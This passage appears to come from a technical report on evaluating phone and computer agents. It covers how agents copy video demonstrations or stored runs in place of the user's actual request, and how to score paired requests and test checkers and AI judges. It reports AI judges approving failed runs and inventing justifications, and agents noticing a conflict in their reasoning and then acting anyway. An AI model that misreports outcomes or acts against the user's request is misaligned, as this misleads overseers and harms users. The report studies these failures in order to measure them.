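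With text, the average fell only slightly, from 65.4% to 64.1%. A written rule doesn't contain the finished song titles, so the agent has to read the songs and apply the rule in both conditions. The video does contain the finished titles for the original songs, so an agent can use them without working out the rule. This also explains why every model did better with video than with text in REPLAY, and why most of that advantage disappeared in RESAMPLE.

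The text runs also serve as a check on whether the new data made the tasks harder, since harder tasks should have lowered success with text too. The check is rough because there are only 13 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the change with text goes from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 18. Success fell 28.2 points more with video than with text, with an interval from 9 to 49, so copying probably matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

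Three of the models also attempted 37 computer tasks without a rule. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 5.4% of them, GLM-5.3-Flash on 8.1% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 2.7%. The benchmark measures how much of a video's help remains when the data change. It can't measure how much harm a misleading video does, because an agent that nearly always fails without guidance can hardly do worse. On the same 37 tasks with new data, a video raised GPT-6 Astra's success to 75.7%. It raised DeepSeek's to only 8.1%, which is two more tasks than without a rule.

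Moving these tasks to a different app did not change the average video success of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so these two models can't have relied much on button positions. The weaker models did better in the new apps, probably because some of those apps were easier to navigate.

The three versions of each rule allow a stricter test, since an agent that always acts the same way can satisfy at most one of them. With video, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 48.6% of the 37 tasks under rule A, 48.6% under rule B and 75.7% under rule C, but it satisfied all three rules on only 37.8%. The comparison of REPLAY and RESAMPLE used only rule C, so GPT-6 Astra's small loss there may make the model look better than it is.

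Misunderstanding the video explains little of this. Before acting, GPT-6 Astra answered a multiple-choice question about the rule correctly 97.3% of the time, but it succeeded in only 57.7% of the runs. Some rules were harder to follow because they conflicted with the model's usual behaviour. In the number puzzle 2048, models did much better when the rule was to maximise the score than when it was to keep the largest tile in a corner.

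### How much of the weakness remains

Mobile-Agent-V did worse on altered requests in 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 seem much less likely to repeat a video blindly, at least on a computer when the data has changed, but weaker models' success rates still fall by nearly half in that situation. A phone agent built on a cheaper model could therefore keep this weakness for some time after the best models have largely overcome it.

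None of these experiments tests a current frontier model on a phone with a request that conflicts with a video demonstration. RESAMPLE is probably easier than such a test, because the agent can see the new songs on the screen and tell that the old titles don't apply. When an agent has to dial 321 after watching a video of someone dialling 123, nothing on the empty keypad shows that the number has changed. It would be surprising if GPT-6 Astra often dialled 123, but its results with new songs don't rule that out.

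*ICLWorld* already has most of the material for a closer test on computers. Every rule exists as text and as video, and every version has its own checking program. A tester could ask in writing for one version of a rule and show a video of another. GPT-6 Astra succeeds on 75.5% of the computer tasks with text alone, which leaves plenty of room to measure a drop caused by a misleading video. Also running the checking program for the version in the video would show how many of the failures came from copying the video instead of following the written request.

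## Scoring the pairs and testing the judge

An agent that succeeds on 80% of matching requests and 80% of altered ones has an average of 80%, but the average leaves open how many pairs it handled correctly. Pair accuracy is the share of instruction pairs in which the agent gets both members right. With ten pairs, this agent fails two matching requests and two altered ones. If all four failures fall in the same two pairs, it gets eight pairs right. If they fall in four different pairs, it gets six right. For success rates $m$ on matching requests and $a$ on altered ones, the limits are

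$$\max(0,\; m + a - 1) \;\le\; \text{pair accuracy} \;\le\; \min(m, a)$$

The table shows four imaginary agents on ten pairs.

| Agent | Both right | Only matching right | Only altered right | Neither right | Average | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: lacks the skill for two tasks | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Q: makes scattered mistakes | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 60% |
| R: copies in four pairs | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 60% |
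| S: ignores the request | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

Agent S, which produces the copying baseline, averages 50%. An agent that does half the tasks perfectly under either wording would have the same average, but Agent S's pair accuracy is zero when the right actions differ within every pair.

Pair accuracy can't distinguish Q from R, so a tester should also publish the four counts. Copying adds to the second column but not to the third. For an on/off flip, the tester should count the pair as right only if the agent handles both requests from both starting positions, because a fixed rule can pass both requests from one position.

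### Pair scores on still screenshots

Jahin and Parvez report this measure, which they call pair-consistency, for the 497 pairs in *GUI-Primitives*. Their strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, clicked the right element for 31.3% of the individual instructions. If its two answers in each pair were independent and equally likely to be right, it would get both right in about 9.8% of the pairs, which is 31.3% squared. For almost every combination of model and relation, pair-consistency was below the squared accuracy. Jahin and Parvez conclude that a model that gets "left of" right is more likely to get "right of" wrong, and that the relation word confuses it.

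However, the squared average is slightly too high a benchmark when a model is better at one member of the pair than the other. Independent answers would get both right at a rate equal to the product of the two success rates, which is smaller than the square of their average. Fifteen of the nineteen models did better on "left of" than on "right of", and the mean gap was 16.9 points. Average accuracy on these two relations was 14.8%. A model with that average and gap would score about 23.3% on "left of" and 6.4% on "right of". Independent answers would then give it 1.5% of the pairs, compared with 2.2% from the square. A preference for the left side of the screen could therefore explain part of the shortfall. In phone tests, the tester should multiply the success rates for matching and altered requests instead of squaring their average.

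The pairs also aren't all minimal. In 253 of the 497, other words in the instructions differ too, such as the verb, which could make one instruction harder than the other.

The clicks themselves provide more direct evidence. Jahin and Parvez counted two clicks as nearly identical if the distance between them was less than 10% of the screenshot's shorter side. This happened in 37% of the failed pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 25% for Opus 4.7 and 24% for GPT-5. GPT-5's figure was 41% before the researchers corrected a software error. OpenAI's service shrinks large images and returns positions on the smaller image, where any two clicks are closer together, so the researchers had to convert the positions back. The uncorrected figure would have made GPT-5 appear to ignore the instruction far more often than it did.

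The 10% limit is also loose for lists. The two candidates in a list are typically 4% of the screen's diagonal apart, or about 8% of the height of a widescreen display. A model that moved to the correct row but missed it by a few pixels could count as having ignored the instruction. Recording which element the agent tapped avoids this problem.

A low pair score doesn't show that a model ignored the request, since most failures came from not finding the candidates. On the 185 items that human annotators approved, Opus 4.7 clicked one of the two candidates only 62 times, but it chose the right one 60 times. Marking the two candidates with numbers raised GPT-5's score from 30% to 87%, which fits this explanation. Opus's score rose only from 31% to 40%, which is hard to reconcile with its 60 correct choices out of 62 unless it had trouble using the marks.

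### How many pairs are enough

Suppose an agent's success rate on ten pairs, the number at each difficulty level in Mobile-Agent-V's test, falls from 90% to 70% when the requests change. This drop could come from just two pairs in which the agent does one request and fails the other. If altering the request made no difference, the failure in each of these pairs would be equally likely to fall on the original or the altered request. Both failures would then fall on the same version half the time, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.5, and the drop is very weak evidence that the change affects the agent's success.

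For $n$ reversals that all go in the same direction, the p-value is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

Five reversals give a p-value of 0.063 and six give 0.031, so it takes at least six to get below the customary threshold of 0.05. Pairs in which the agent gets both requests right or both wrong don't affect the result. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing paired yes-or-no results.

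Six reversals mean a drop of 60 percentage points over ten pairs, but only 20 over all thirty pairs in Mobile-Agent-V's test. If one pair goes the other way, the tester needs eight in the main direction to get a p-value below 0.05.

Many statistics packages offer an approximate version of the test, based on $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of reversals in each direction. The approximation is unreliable for counts this small. With four reversals in one direction and none in the other, the approximate p-value is 0.046, but the exact one is 0.125.

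A small test can easily miss a real weakness. If an agent copies the demonstration in a fifth of all pairs and otherwise always succeeds, the chance of seeing six or more reversals is below 1% with ten pairs and about 84% with forty.

A perfect score on a small test also leaves much uncertainty. If an agent gets ten out of ten pairs right, the 95% confidence interval for its true pair accuracy extends down to 69%. The agent would need to get 72 out of 72 pairs right to raise the lower limit to 95%.

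These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, which may not hold if they resemble each other. The 71 containment pairs in *GUI-Primitives* refer to only four anchor elements, such as a panel, so Jahin and Parvez recalculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of items that share an anchor. Similarly, ten pairs of phone numbers entered on the same keypad are weaker evidence about an agent than ten pairs from ten apps.

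### Running each pair more than once

A reversal can also be luck. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every request, regardless of wording, it will succeed on the matching request and fail on the altered one in 16% of pairs, and do the opposite in another 16%. Ten pairs would then contain about three reversals on average, even without any copying.

Agents can vary considerably from run to run. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, an April 2026 study of desktop tasks, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in the OSWorld benchmark. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so on about 42% of the tasks it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on exactly the same request.

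They summarise repeated runs with a measure written Pass^k, the estimated chance that $k$ runs of the same task all succeed. If the agent succeeds in $c_x$ out of $n$ runs on task $x$, then

$$\text{Pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c_x}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

This is the ordinary success rate when $k = 1$ and the share of tasks the agent solves every time when $k = n$.

For a pair of requests, if an agent succeeds in $c_m$ of $n$ runs on the matching request and $c_a$ of $n$ on the altered one, the estimated chance of getting both right on one attempt each is $c_m c_a / n^2$. An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs on each request scores 64% on that pair. Under a stricter rule that requires success in all ten runs, it scores zero. The 64% figure describes typical performance, while the stricter rule suits requests such as payments, where one wrong action in ten would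 be unacceptable.

Repeated runs can't replace additional pairs. In three runs per task, the GPT-5 agent had an average success rate of 57.6% and solved 45.4% of the tasks all three times. If every task had been equally hard, that second figure would have been only about 19% (0.576 cubed). The tasks must therefore differ greatly in difficulty, with many that the agent nearly always solves and many that it nearly always fails. Ten runs on each of ten pairs give a good estimate for those ten pairs, but a less reliable estimate for other pairs than one run on each of a hundred pairs would.

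A tester can avoid this mistake by counting the successes on each request in a pair and treating the difference as a single observation. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for such comparisons. It ranks the differences by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly go in one direction. A drop from four successes in five runs to two then counts as evidence, whereas a test based only on whether all five runs succeeded would show no difference.

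Tests need repeating even when the model's output is set to be deterministic. With that setting, an agent based on a small Qwen model solved 29.3% of tasks on average but only 16.6% in all three runs, down from 22.2% with ordinary settings. Two other models became more reliable. Small differences in timing or in what the screen shows can apparently still change what an agent does.

Vague instructions add to the variation. When the researchers rewrote the OSWorld requests to state the success criteria explicitly, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. If only the altered request in a pair is vague, as "open three-finger screenshots" is, the vagueness may make the agent do worse on it, and the tester may blame the demonstration.

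### Checking the phone

To compute any of these statistics, the tester must know which runs succeeded. For many phone tasks, a short program can determine this by reading data from the device. *B-MoCA*, the set of phone tasks used earlier to test agents with recorded examples, has such a program for each of its 131 tasks. The programs check system logs, data stored by apps, and attributes of items on the screen, such as whether a checkbox is ticked.

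Some of the rules would work well in a paired test, but others would accept the wrong member of a pair. The table is based on the rules as Lee and colleagues printed them.

| Request | What the rule requires | Could the wrong action pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on Wi-Fi | A log entry containing "enable=true" | No, turning it off gives "enable=false" |
| Call 311311 | A call screen showing 311311 | No |
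| Decrease screen brightness | A log entry for a manual change in brightness | Yes, an increase also matches |
| Increase alarm volume | A log entry from the settings software mentioning "ALARM" | Yes, if a decrease produces a similar entry |
| Increase Wikipedia's text size to 180% | A stored value of −5 | Yes, the rule for 50% has the same value |

The last row is probably a misprint, since another task involving 180% has a value of 8. If the software contains the same mistake, an agent that sets the text to 180% fails and one that shrinks it to 50% passes. The tester can catch such errors by carrying out both requests by hand before the experiment and confirming that each rule accepts one result and rejects the other.

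Rules based on log entries can also misjudge on/off requests. If Wi-Fi is already on and the user asks for it to be on, an agent that correctly leaves the switch alone produces no new log entry. *B-MoCA* would count the run as a failure once the agent reached the step limit. A rule that reads the current setting would give the right result, but the tester still needs the log to catch an agent that turns Wi-Fi off and on again, as OS-Atlas did.

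*B-MoCA* also ends a run as soon as the rule detects success. Suppose the user asks for 321, and the agent calls 123 as in the video, hangs up and then calls 321. The rule detects a call screen with the right number and counts the run as a success, even though the agent called the wrong number first. Checking only the last screen would also count this run as a success.

The phone's call log would show the mistake, so a better rule requires exactly one new call, to 321. A call to 123 followed by one to 321 suggests that the agent copied the video first and then corrected itself. The same approach works for messages and alarms. A rule that only checks for an alarm at 13:30 would miss an unwanted second alarm at the time shown in the video.

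Stopping at the first success also hides later mistakes, such as the agent going back to the video and undoing its work. The tester should let the agent decide when it has finished, then check the phone.

### What screenshots leave out

Some apps keep no log or database that the tester can read. For these, testers usually rely on a judge, here an AI model that decides whether the agent's actions fulfilled the request. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges on the 116 phone tasks in AndroidWorld. For runs by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a judge that saw only the request and the last screenshot was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 87.9% for one that saw all the screenshots and actions.

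Their own judge, VAGEN, reached 93.1%. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, looks at earlier screenshots if it needs more evidence, and finally operates the phone itself, for example by opening a settings page. On 116 tasks, it led the judge with the full recording by only six runs, so it is plausible that operating the phone helps, but this comparison doesn't firmly establish it.

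In the dialling example, such a judge could open the call history and find the earlier call to 123. But it stops once it has enough evidence, so it might accept a final screen showing a call to 321 without checking the history. The judge's instructions should therefore require it to look for unwanted actions as well as the requested result.

Written rules can be wrong when a judge is right. On desktop tasks, VAGEN agreed with the benchmark's checking programs on 83.1% of the Claude agent's runs, but it agreed with human evaluators on 92.9%. Cui and colleagues attribute much of the difference to programs that reject valid solutions. When a rule and a judge disagree, a person should look at the run.

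### Keeping the run and changing the request

A judge can overlook a changed word, just as an agent can. The tester can check for this by pairing the same recorded run with a changed request.

Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, used such pairs to evaluate VeriSafe Agent, a system that checks a phone agent's actions before they take effect. (This is a different Lee from the one who led *B-MoCA*.) They collected 150 instructions, each with a sequence of actions that fulfils it, then altered each instruction so that the same actions no longer fulfilled it. For instance, they changed a request to check the top-selling books in Play Books to ask for newly released ones. The checker should accept the actions under the original instruction and reject them under the altered one. A checker that only tests whether the actions look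 sensible would give the same verdict both times and score 50%.

VeriSafe Agent avoids judging each action afresh by translating the request into logical conditions before the run. In its notation, "dial 321" might become

$$\text{CallInfo}(\text{number} = 321) \rightarrow \text{Call}$$

$$\text{Call} \wedge \text{CallResult}(\text{started} = \text{True}) \rightarrow \text{Done}$$

The first rule allows the call only if the number entered is 321. The second rule is that the task is complete once that call has started. If the user asks for 123 instead, only the number in the first rule changes.

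GPT-4o writes the rules, choosing from a list of states that the app's developers defined. A program checks their grammar. A second model then turns the rules back into ordinary language, and a third compares the result with the original request. If the translation lost a detail, such as the order of the digits, this comparison may catch it.

During the run, an ordinary program predicts what each action would change in the app and checks that change against the rules. A mismatch at a preparatory step produces only a warning, because an agent typing 321 has to pass through 3 and 32 first. At a critical step, such as placing the call, the program blocks the action unless every condition holds. But the agent has to mark the step as critical. If it presses the call button without marking the step, it gets a warning at most, and the program lets the action through on the second attempt.

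### The errors behind 98.33%

The best version of VeriSafe Agent judged 295 of the 300 cases correctly (98.33%). It wrongly rejected four of the 150 valid runs (2.7%) and wrongly accepted one of the 150 invalid runs (0.7%).

By the same counts, the checker's own pair accuracy is about 97%, or 145 or 146 of the 150 pairs. The four false alarms must fall in four different pairs, and the miss falls either in one of those or in a fifth. One miss in 150 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3.7%.

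This version could draw on a stored list of relevant conditions, which may not be available for a new request. Without the list, accuracy was 94.3%, or about 17 errors. The researchers had no access to the apps' source code, so they labelled the screens by hand. The results depend on those labels being accurate, and a developer's definitions would need to be accurate too.

Lee, Im and colleagues compared VeriSafe Agent with two checkers that use GPT-4o to review each action directly. One reviews the action before it happens, and the other reviews it afterwards, using the resulting screen as evidence. On 125 fairly simple instructions, which took under six steps on average, the second checker did about as well as VeriSafe Agent, but it can only detect a wrong action after the agent has taken it.

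On 25 complex instructions averaging 19 steps, the checker that reviews actions before they are taken raised a false alarm on 15 of the 25 valid runs (60%). It also caught many of the invalid runs, but that is little evidence that it judges well, because a checker that rejects everything would catch them all. A report therefore has to give a judge's results on valid and invalid runs together.

Long runs make such false alarms likely. If a checker wrongly objects to 5% of correct actions, independently, and one objection is enough to reject the run, it rejects about 25% of valid six-step runs and 62% of valid nineteen-step runs. VeriSafe Agent uses a model to interpret the request only once, so longer runs don't create more chances for this kind of error.

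The system also sends its objections to the agent, which can then try again. With this feedback, an agent that had failed 15 of the 25 complex tasks completed 13 of them, but with feedback from the two GPT-4o checkers it completed none. Such feedback is useful in a product, but in a paired test, reminding the agent of the right number would hide the copying that the tester wants to measure, so the checker should only record its verdicts.

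### When similar text counts as equal

Exact comparison of text would reject "January 1st" when the request contains "Jan 01". VeriSafe Agent therefore converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and treats them as equivalent if their cosine similarity reaches a threshold:

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} \ge 0.7$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the two lists. The measure is 1 when they point in the same direction and usually lower for texts with less related meanings.

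This could fail on the values used in a paired test. "Blacklist" and "whitelist" share a subject, as do "Workshop on Annual Report" and "Review session for Annual Report", the calendar events in an earlier example. If such a pair scores above 0.7 for similarity, the checker accepts the wrong item. The researchers chose the threshold from their own trials but don't report how it handles near-identical values. One miss in 150 suggests it caused little trouble on their altered instructions, though "top-selling" and "newly released" are easier to tell apart than two phone numbers that share their digits.

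The system can compare values exactly if it stores them as numbers, dates or times. But developers often store phone numbers as text to preserve leading zeros, and 123 and 321 might then go through the similarity check instead. A tester can calculate the similarity of the two values in every pair beforehand. For digits, it is safer to remove spaces and punctuation and require an exact match.

### Judges that approve too much

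A more widespread problem is that judges based on general-purpose models tend to approve runs that failed. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) named this agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, after having such models judge about 1,300 recorded runs on simulated websites and desktop computers. Some of the judges wrote out reasons why a plainly flawed run was correct.

The table shows, for five of the judges, the percentage of successful runs each approved and the percentage of failed runs each caught, before and after the researchers' remedy.

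| Judge | Successes approved | Failures caught | Successes approved, with remedy | Failures caught, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96 | 34 | 90 | 51 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96 | 40 | 92 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 55 | 88 | 76 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 64 | 87 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 78 | 85 | 87 |

GPT-5 was much less lenient than the smaller models, so the strongest judges of late 2026 may have less of this bias. None of the runs came from phones, but the judging method isn't specific to computers.

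Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote didn't help. A vote improves accuracy when the right verdict is the most common one, but for failed runs on the simulated websites, a single sampled verdict from the unaided judge was right only 48% of the time. Using a judge from a different developer than the agent's model didn't solve the problem either.

A lenient judge makes copying look rarer than it is. Let $t$ be the share of successful runs that the judge approves and $f$ the share of failed runs that it catches. An agent with true success rate $p$ then gets a measured rate of $pt + (1-p)(1-f)$. If the judge errs equally often on both kinds of request,

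$$\text{measured gap} = (t + f - 1) \times \text{true gap}$$

Suppose an agent truly succeeds on 90% of matching requests and 50% of altered ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, $t + f - 1$ is 0.49, so the 40-point gap would be measured as about 20 points. With the remedy, it would be measured as about 26.

The real distortion could be larger, because an agent that copies the demonstration performs the wrong task competently. It opens the right app, enters a number and starts a call without visible trouble. A judge that relies on general plausibility may approve such a run more readily than one in which the agent got lost.

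The remedy, self-grounded verification, splits the judgement into two steps. First, the model gets only the request and the opening screenshot, and describes what a successful run should look like. Then it gets the whole run and judges it using that description. Across the models tested, this raised the share of failures caught by up to 25 points and overall accuracy by up to 14 points.

VeriSafe Agent also determines what the request requires before it considers the agent's actions. For "dial 321", a judge that has already written down that the call must go to 321 should be less likely to accept a call to 123. But stricter judges also reject more good runs. With the remedy, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 88% of the successful runs, down from 94%. Andrade and colleagues attribute some of these rejections to lenient checking programs, which count a run as successful even if the agent buys the first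 item in a list without confirming that it is the cheapest.

A tester can measure a judge's leniency on the pairs in the experiment without running the agent again. For example, if one recording shows a call to 123 and another shows a call to 321, the tester can give the judge each recording with each request. The judge should approve only the two combinations, out of four, in which the call matches the request. The judge's prompt should leave out the demonstration, because a judge that sees the video of 123 may compare the run with the video instead of the request.

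## Finding out why an agent carried out the wrong request

If an agent calls 123 when the user asked for 321, it most likely copied the demonstration, especially if its prompt favours the video, as Mobile-Agent-V's does. Running the same request without the demonstration tests this. If the agent still calls 123, the number probably came from somewhere else, such as a stored record of an earlier run. An agent can also get on/off requests wrong by tapping too readily or misreading the switch.

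### Retrieving the wrong stored run

Many agents keep records of past runs to do repeated tasks faster or more reliably. When a new request arrives, a typical system compares the request's embedding (its meaning as a list of numbers) with those of stored requests, as VeriSafe Agent does with text values. If the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, the system reuses the record. With a cache, it repeats the stored answer or actions without calling the model again, while with a memory, it adds the record to the model's prompt, where the record works much like a demonstration.

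Requests that call for different actions can have closer embeddings than two wordings of the same request. Basu (2026), in *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, gives a similarity of 0.91 for "check email" and "send email", but 0.65 for paraphrases of a single request. Any similarity threshold low enough to accept the paraphrases would also accept the wrong action. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), a sentence has a similarity of 0.94 with its negation and 0.82 with a paraphrase.

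These are individual examples, and other embedding models will give different numbers. *Context-Driven Index Trimming* (2024) uses "turned on the radio" and "turned off the radio" to illustrate phrases that look similar but have opposite meanings, but it doesn't give a similarity score. A tester can use the agent's embedding model to calculate the similarity score between "turn on auto brightness" and "turn off auto brightness", then compare it with the system's threshold.

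Basu also measured how often such a cache gives wrong answers, using 1,193 English commands of the kind people give to voice assistants and smart-home devices. With a threshold of 0.70, the cache reused an answer for 16.9% of the commands, and 83.1% of the reused answers were right. Raising the threshold to 0.85 cut reuse to 5.6% of commands but increased the share of right answers only to 84.8%.

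Even these figures are probably too favourable for paired requests. Basu sorted the commands into twenty broad classes, one of which includes finding a recipe, getting directions and recommending a film. If a reused answer counts as right whenever it comes from the same class, the test misses many errors in the details. *TweakLLM* (2025) reports that about 10% of reused answers were wrong on pairs of Quora questions at a threshold of 0.70.

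*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains why adjusting the threshold can't fully solve the problem. For a stored request $k$, let $A_k$ be the set of new requests the cache accepts as similar enough, and $V_k$ the set that the stored answer fulfils. The cache errs on every request in $A_k$ but not in $V_k$. An altered instruction is never in $V_k$, but its similar wording makes it likely to be in $A_k$, so paired tests are unusually hard for a cache.

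Two papers propose remedies that separate a procedure from the details of a particular request. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping agent that has stored the steps for buying batteries. An ordinary similarity cache could return those steps when the user asks for a USB cable. The paper's system instead stores a small program that extracts the item's name from each request and inserts it into the steps. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing names and numbers from stored plans and looking plans up by a keyword for the request's general purpose.

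Both approaches should work for "dial 321", where only the number changes. On/off requests need more care because if the keyword for both is "auto brightness", the lookup can't distinguish on from off, so the system has to do that when it adapts the plan.

*MobiAgent* (2025) uses the similarity of two task descriptions to predict how many initial steps the tasks share. This is reasonable for most tasks, but "dial 123" and "dial 321" are so similar that the system could predict many shared steps, even though the correct steps differ at the first digit.

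### Repeating what the record contains

Retrieving a record with the wrong details does harm only if the agent then follows those details. In *DeltaReplay*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on AndroidWorld with an agent built on Qwen3.8-Flash. For 22 tasks, the agent's memory held a successful run of a slightly different request, made from the same template but with different values, such as another name or date.

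| Use of the stored run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Not used | 63.6% |
| Replayed exactly | 9.1% |
| Placed in the prompt | 77.3% |
| Checked at each step, with values replaced | 86.4% |

Exact replay completed two tasks, compared with 14 for the agent without a memory. With the record in the prompt, however, the agent completed 17. The model could read the new request alongside the old run, and the useful steps seem to have helped more than the wrong values hurt.

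Less relevant records did more harm. On 48 tasks where the memory held only other tasks from the same app, adding records to the prompt lowered the success rate from 39.6% to 25.0%. On 26 tasks where the memory held nothing from the app, the rate fell from 30.8% to 11.5%. Each task ran only once per method, and an AI judge decided which runs succeeded, but the agent completed seven and five fewer tasks, while two sets of runs that should have performed equally differed by one task. Evidently, a retrieved record can make an agent do worse even when the agent doesn't copy a value from it.

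In the last row of the table, the researchers' system decides at each step whether to repeat the stored action, replace an old value, or let the model choose. It finds old values by comparing the two requests word by word. For example, a tap contains an old value if the tapped item's label includes a word or number found only in the old request.

Read literally, that rule would miss the key marked 1 when the old request was "dial 123", because "1" isn't a separate number in the request. It would also miss a switch labelled just "Auto brightness". A diagram in the paper shows the system adapting a Wi-Fi request from off to on, so the software may handle switches better than the written rule suggests. Both cases are worth testing.

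In *Reuse, Rewrite, or Reject*, Bai, Zhang and Feng (2026) ran a similar comparison on physical phones with five models. When a value in the request changed, replay alone succeeded 44–54% of the time, depending on the model. When the request stayed the same but the phone's state had changed, it succeeded 49–60% of the time. Their full system checks the screen before and after each reused action and lets the model take over if a check fails. It succeeded 93–98% of the time in both conditions. The size of this improvement is hard to judge because their main results table reports the product of the two success rates, 41–59%, as success with replay.

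Replay alone did far better here than in the AndroidWorld test, so how much copying hurts performance depends heavily on which tasks the tester chooses. The result for changed states is also relevant to requests that are already satisfied.

### How closely agents follow past experience

Agents that don't operate phones also tend to follow retrieved records. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, that query health records, plan a car's path or identify network attacks. The more similar a new task was to the retrieved one, the more similar the agent's output was to the stored output. The researchers call this the experience-following property.

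The correlation alone doesn't show that the agents copied. Similar tasks usually have similar right answers, so an agent that worked out every answer from scratch would show the same pattern. In a more convincing comparison, the researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones, and its performance immediately improved. Only the outputs had changed, so errors in them must have affected what the agent did.

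These errors can accumulate. The health-records agent answered 38.9% of queries correctly when it stored only correct runs, but 13.0% when it stored every run, below the 16.9% it achieved with a fixed set of correct examples. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) also describes how an error can influence a new run and then become part of a general lesson the agent writes from that run. Deleting the original record would not remove the lesson.

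Storing only correct runs doesn't prevent mistakes on altered instructions. A run that dialled 123 when the user wanted 123 would pass any quality check, but its digits are wrong for a user who wants a different number. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey, points out that even corrected records can cause errors after a small change in context.

If the agent stores its run on the matching instruction, it may retrieve that run when the altered instruction follows, which can mislead the tester about why the agent carried out the wrong request. Restoring the phone doesn't erase memory stored on a server, so the tester also has to clear the agent's memory before every run.

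*EchoPath* (2026), which concerns desktop agents, separates three decisions: whether to store a run, whether to retrieve it for a new task, and whether its actions fit the current screen. A useful log covers all three. It includes the retrieved run, the request that produced it and the similarity score, and marks each action as replayed or chosen by the model. If the software doesn't record which actions were replayed, unusually fast steps suggest replay, because replay doesn't have to wait for the model.

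To confirm the cause, the tester repeats the request with the agent's memory empty. The tester can also store a run that calls 472, show a video of someone calling 123, and ask the agent to call 619. The tester can then tell from the number in the call log whether the agent followed the stored run, the video or the request.

### Acting when it should stop

An agent may also tap a switch that is already in the right position because it tends to act whenever it receives a request. In Wu and colleagues' toggle tests, agents made many such taps even though they had no demonstration to copy. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency with requests that no action can properly fulfil.

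The ConflictGUI benchmark pairs ordinary requests about Android screenshots with conflicting versions. Some conflicting requests contradict themselves, such as a request to save a file by tapping the delete button. Others contradict the screen, such as a request to tap the red button when every button is blue. AI models wrote the conflicts and people checked them. The agent chooses one action for each screenshot, and when the request is a conflicting one, the correct action is to stop and report failure.

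The table shows how often agents were right on ordinary requests and how often they correctly stopped on conflicting ones, averaged over the two kinds of conflict.

| Model | Ordinary requests, no help | Conflicts, no help | Conflicts, prompt to check first | Conflicts, ConflictGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 2.8% | 49.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 21.5% | 50.3% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% | 8.4% | 41.8% | 77.8% |
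| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.6% | 5.1% | 23.7% | 44.4% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 74.6% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 55.4% |

Without a prompt to check whether the request made sense, GPT-5 almost never stopped. Adding that prompt raised its score to about 50%, so GPT-5 must have been able to see the conflict in many of the cases it had failed. The same prompt had little effect on UI-Venus, a model trained to operate screens.

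Huang and colleagues also report false execution, the share of conflicts where the agent chose the type of action that the original request needed. For GPT-5 without help, it was about 75%. This measure doesn't require the agent to tap the same place, so it is stronger evidence that the agent was ready to act than that it carried out the impossible request.

In some outputs, the agent acted without checking the request. In others, it mentioned the conflict between the request and the demonstration in its reasoning, then acted anyway. A prompt may help with the first problem, but the second requires a change in how the agent gets from its reasoning to an action.

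ConflictGuard, the researchers' remedy, combines the prompt with a change to the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes its input. Using pairs of ordinary and conflicting requests, the researchers find a direction $d_c$ in which the activations shift for each kind of conflict $c$. They find another direction, $v$, that separates stopping from tapping. In simplified form, the change is

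$$h' = h + m\,\alpha\,v, \qquad m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(h, d_c) > \theta_c \text{ for either kind of conflict} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the model's activation, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change and $\theta_c$ is a threshold. If neither kind of conflict reaches its threshold, the activation does not change.

Across five openly available models, ConflictGuard raised correct stopping from 6.9% to 58.6%, while success on ordinary requests fell only from 75.8% to 73.2%. The threshold is essential because applying the change to every request cut UI-TARS's success on ordinary requests from 76.8% to 29.2%. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can't use it on GPT-5.

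In a small test on 50 longer tasks, where the conflict appeared only after several steps, Qwen3-VL-8B stopped correctly in 2% of cases without help, 12% with the prompt and 36% with ConflictGuard. Noticing a problem halfway through a task therefore seems much harder than noticing it on a single screen.

An agent asked to turn on a switch that is already on should stop, as it should in these conflicts, but it should report success instead of failure. Teaching agents to report failure could therefore lead them to report it even when a request is already satisfied, and ConflictGUI doesn't test this.

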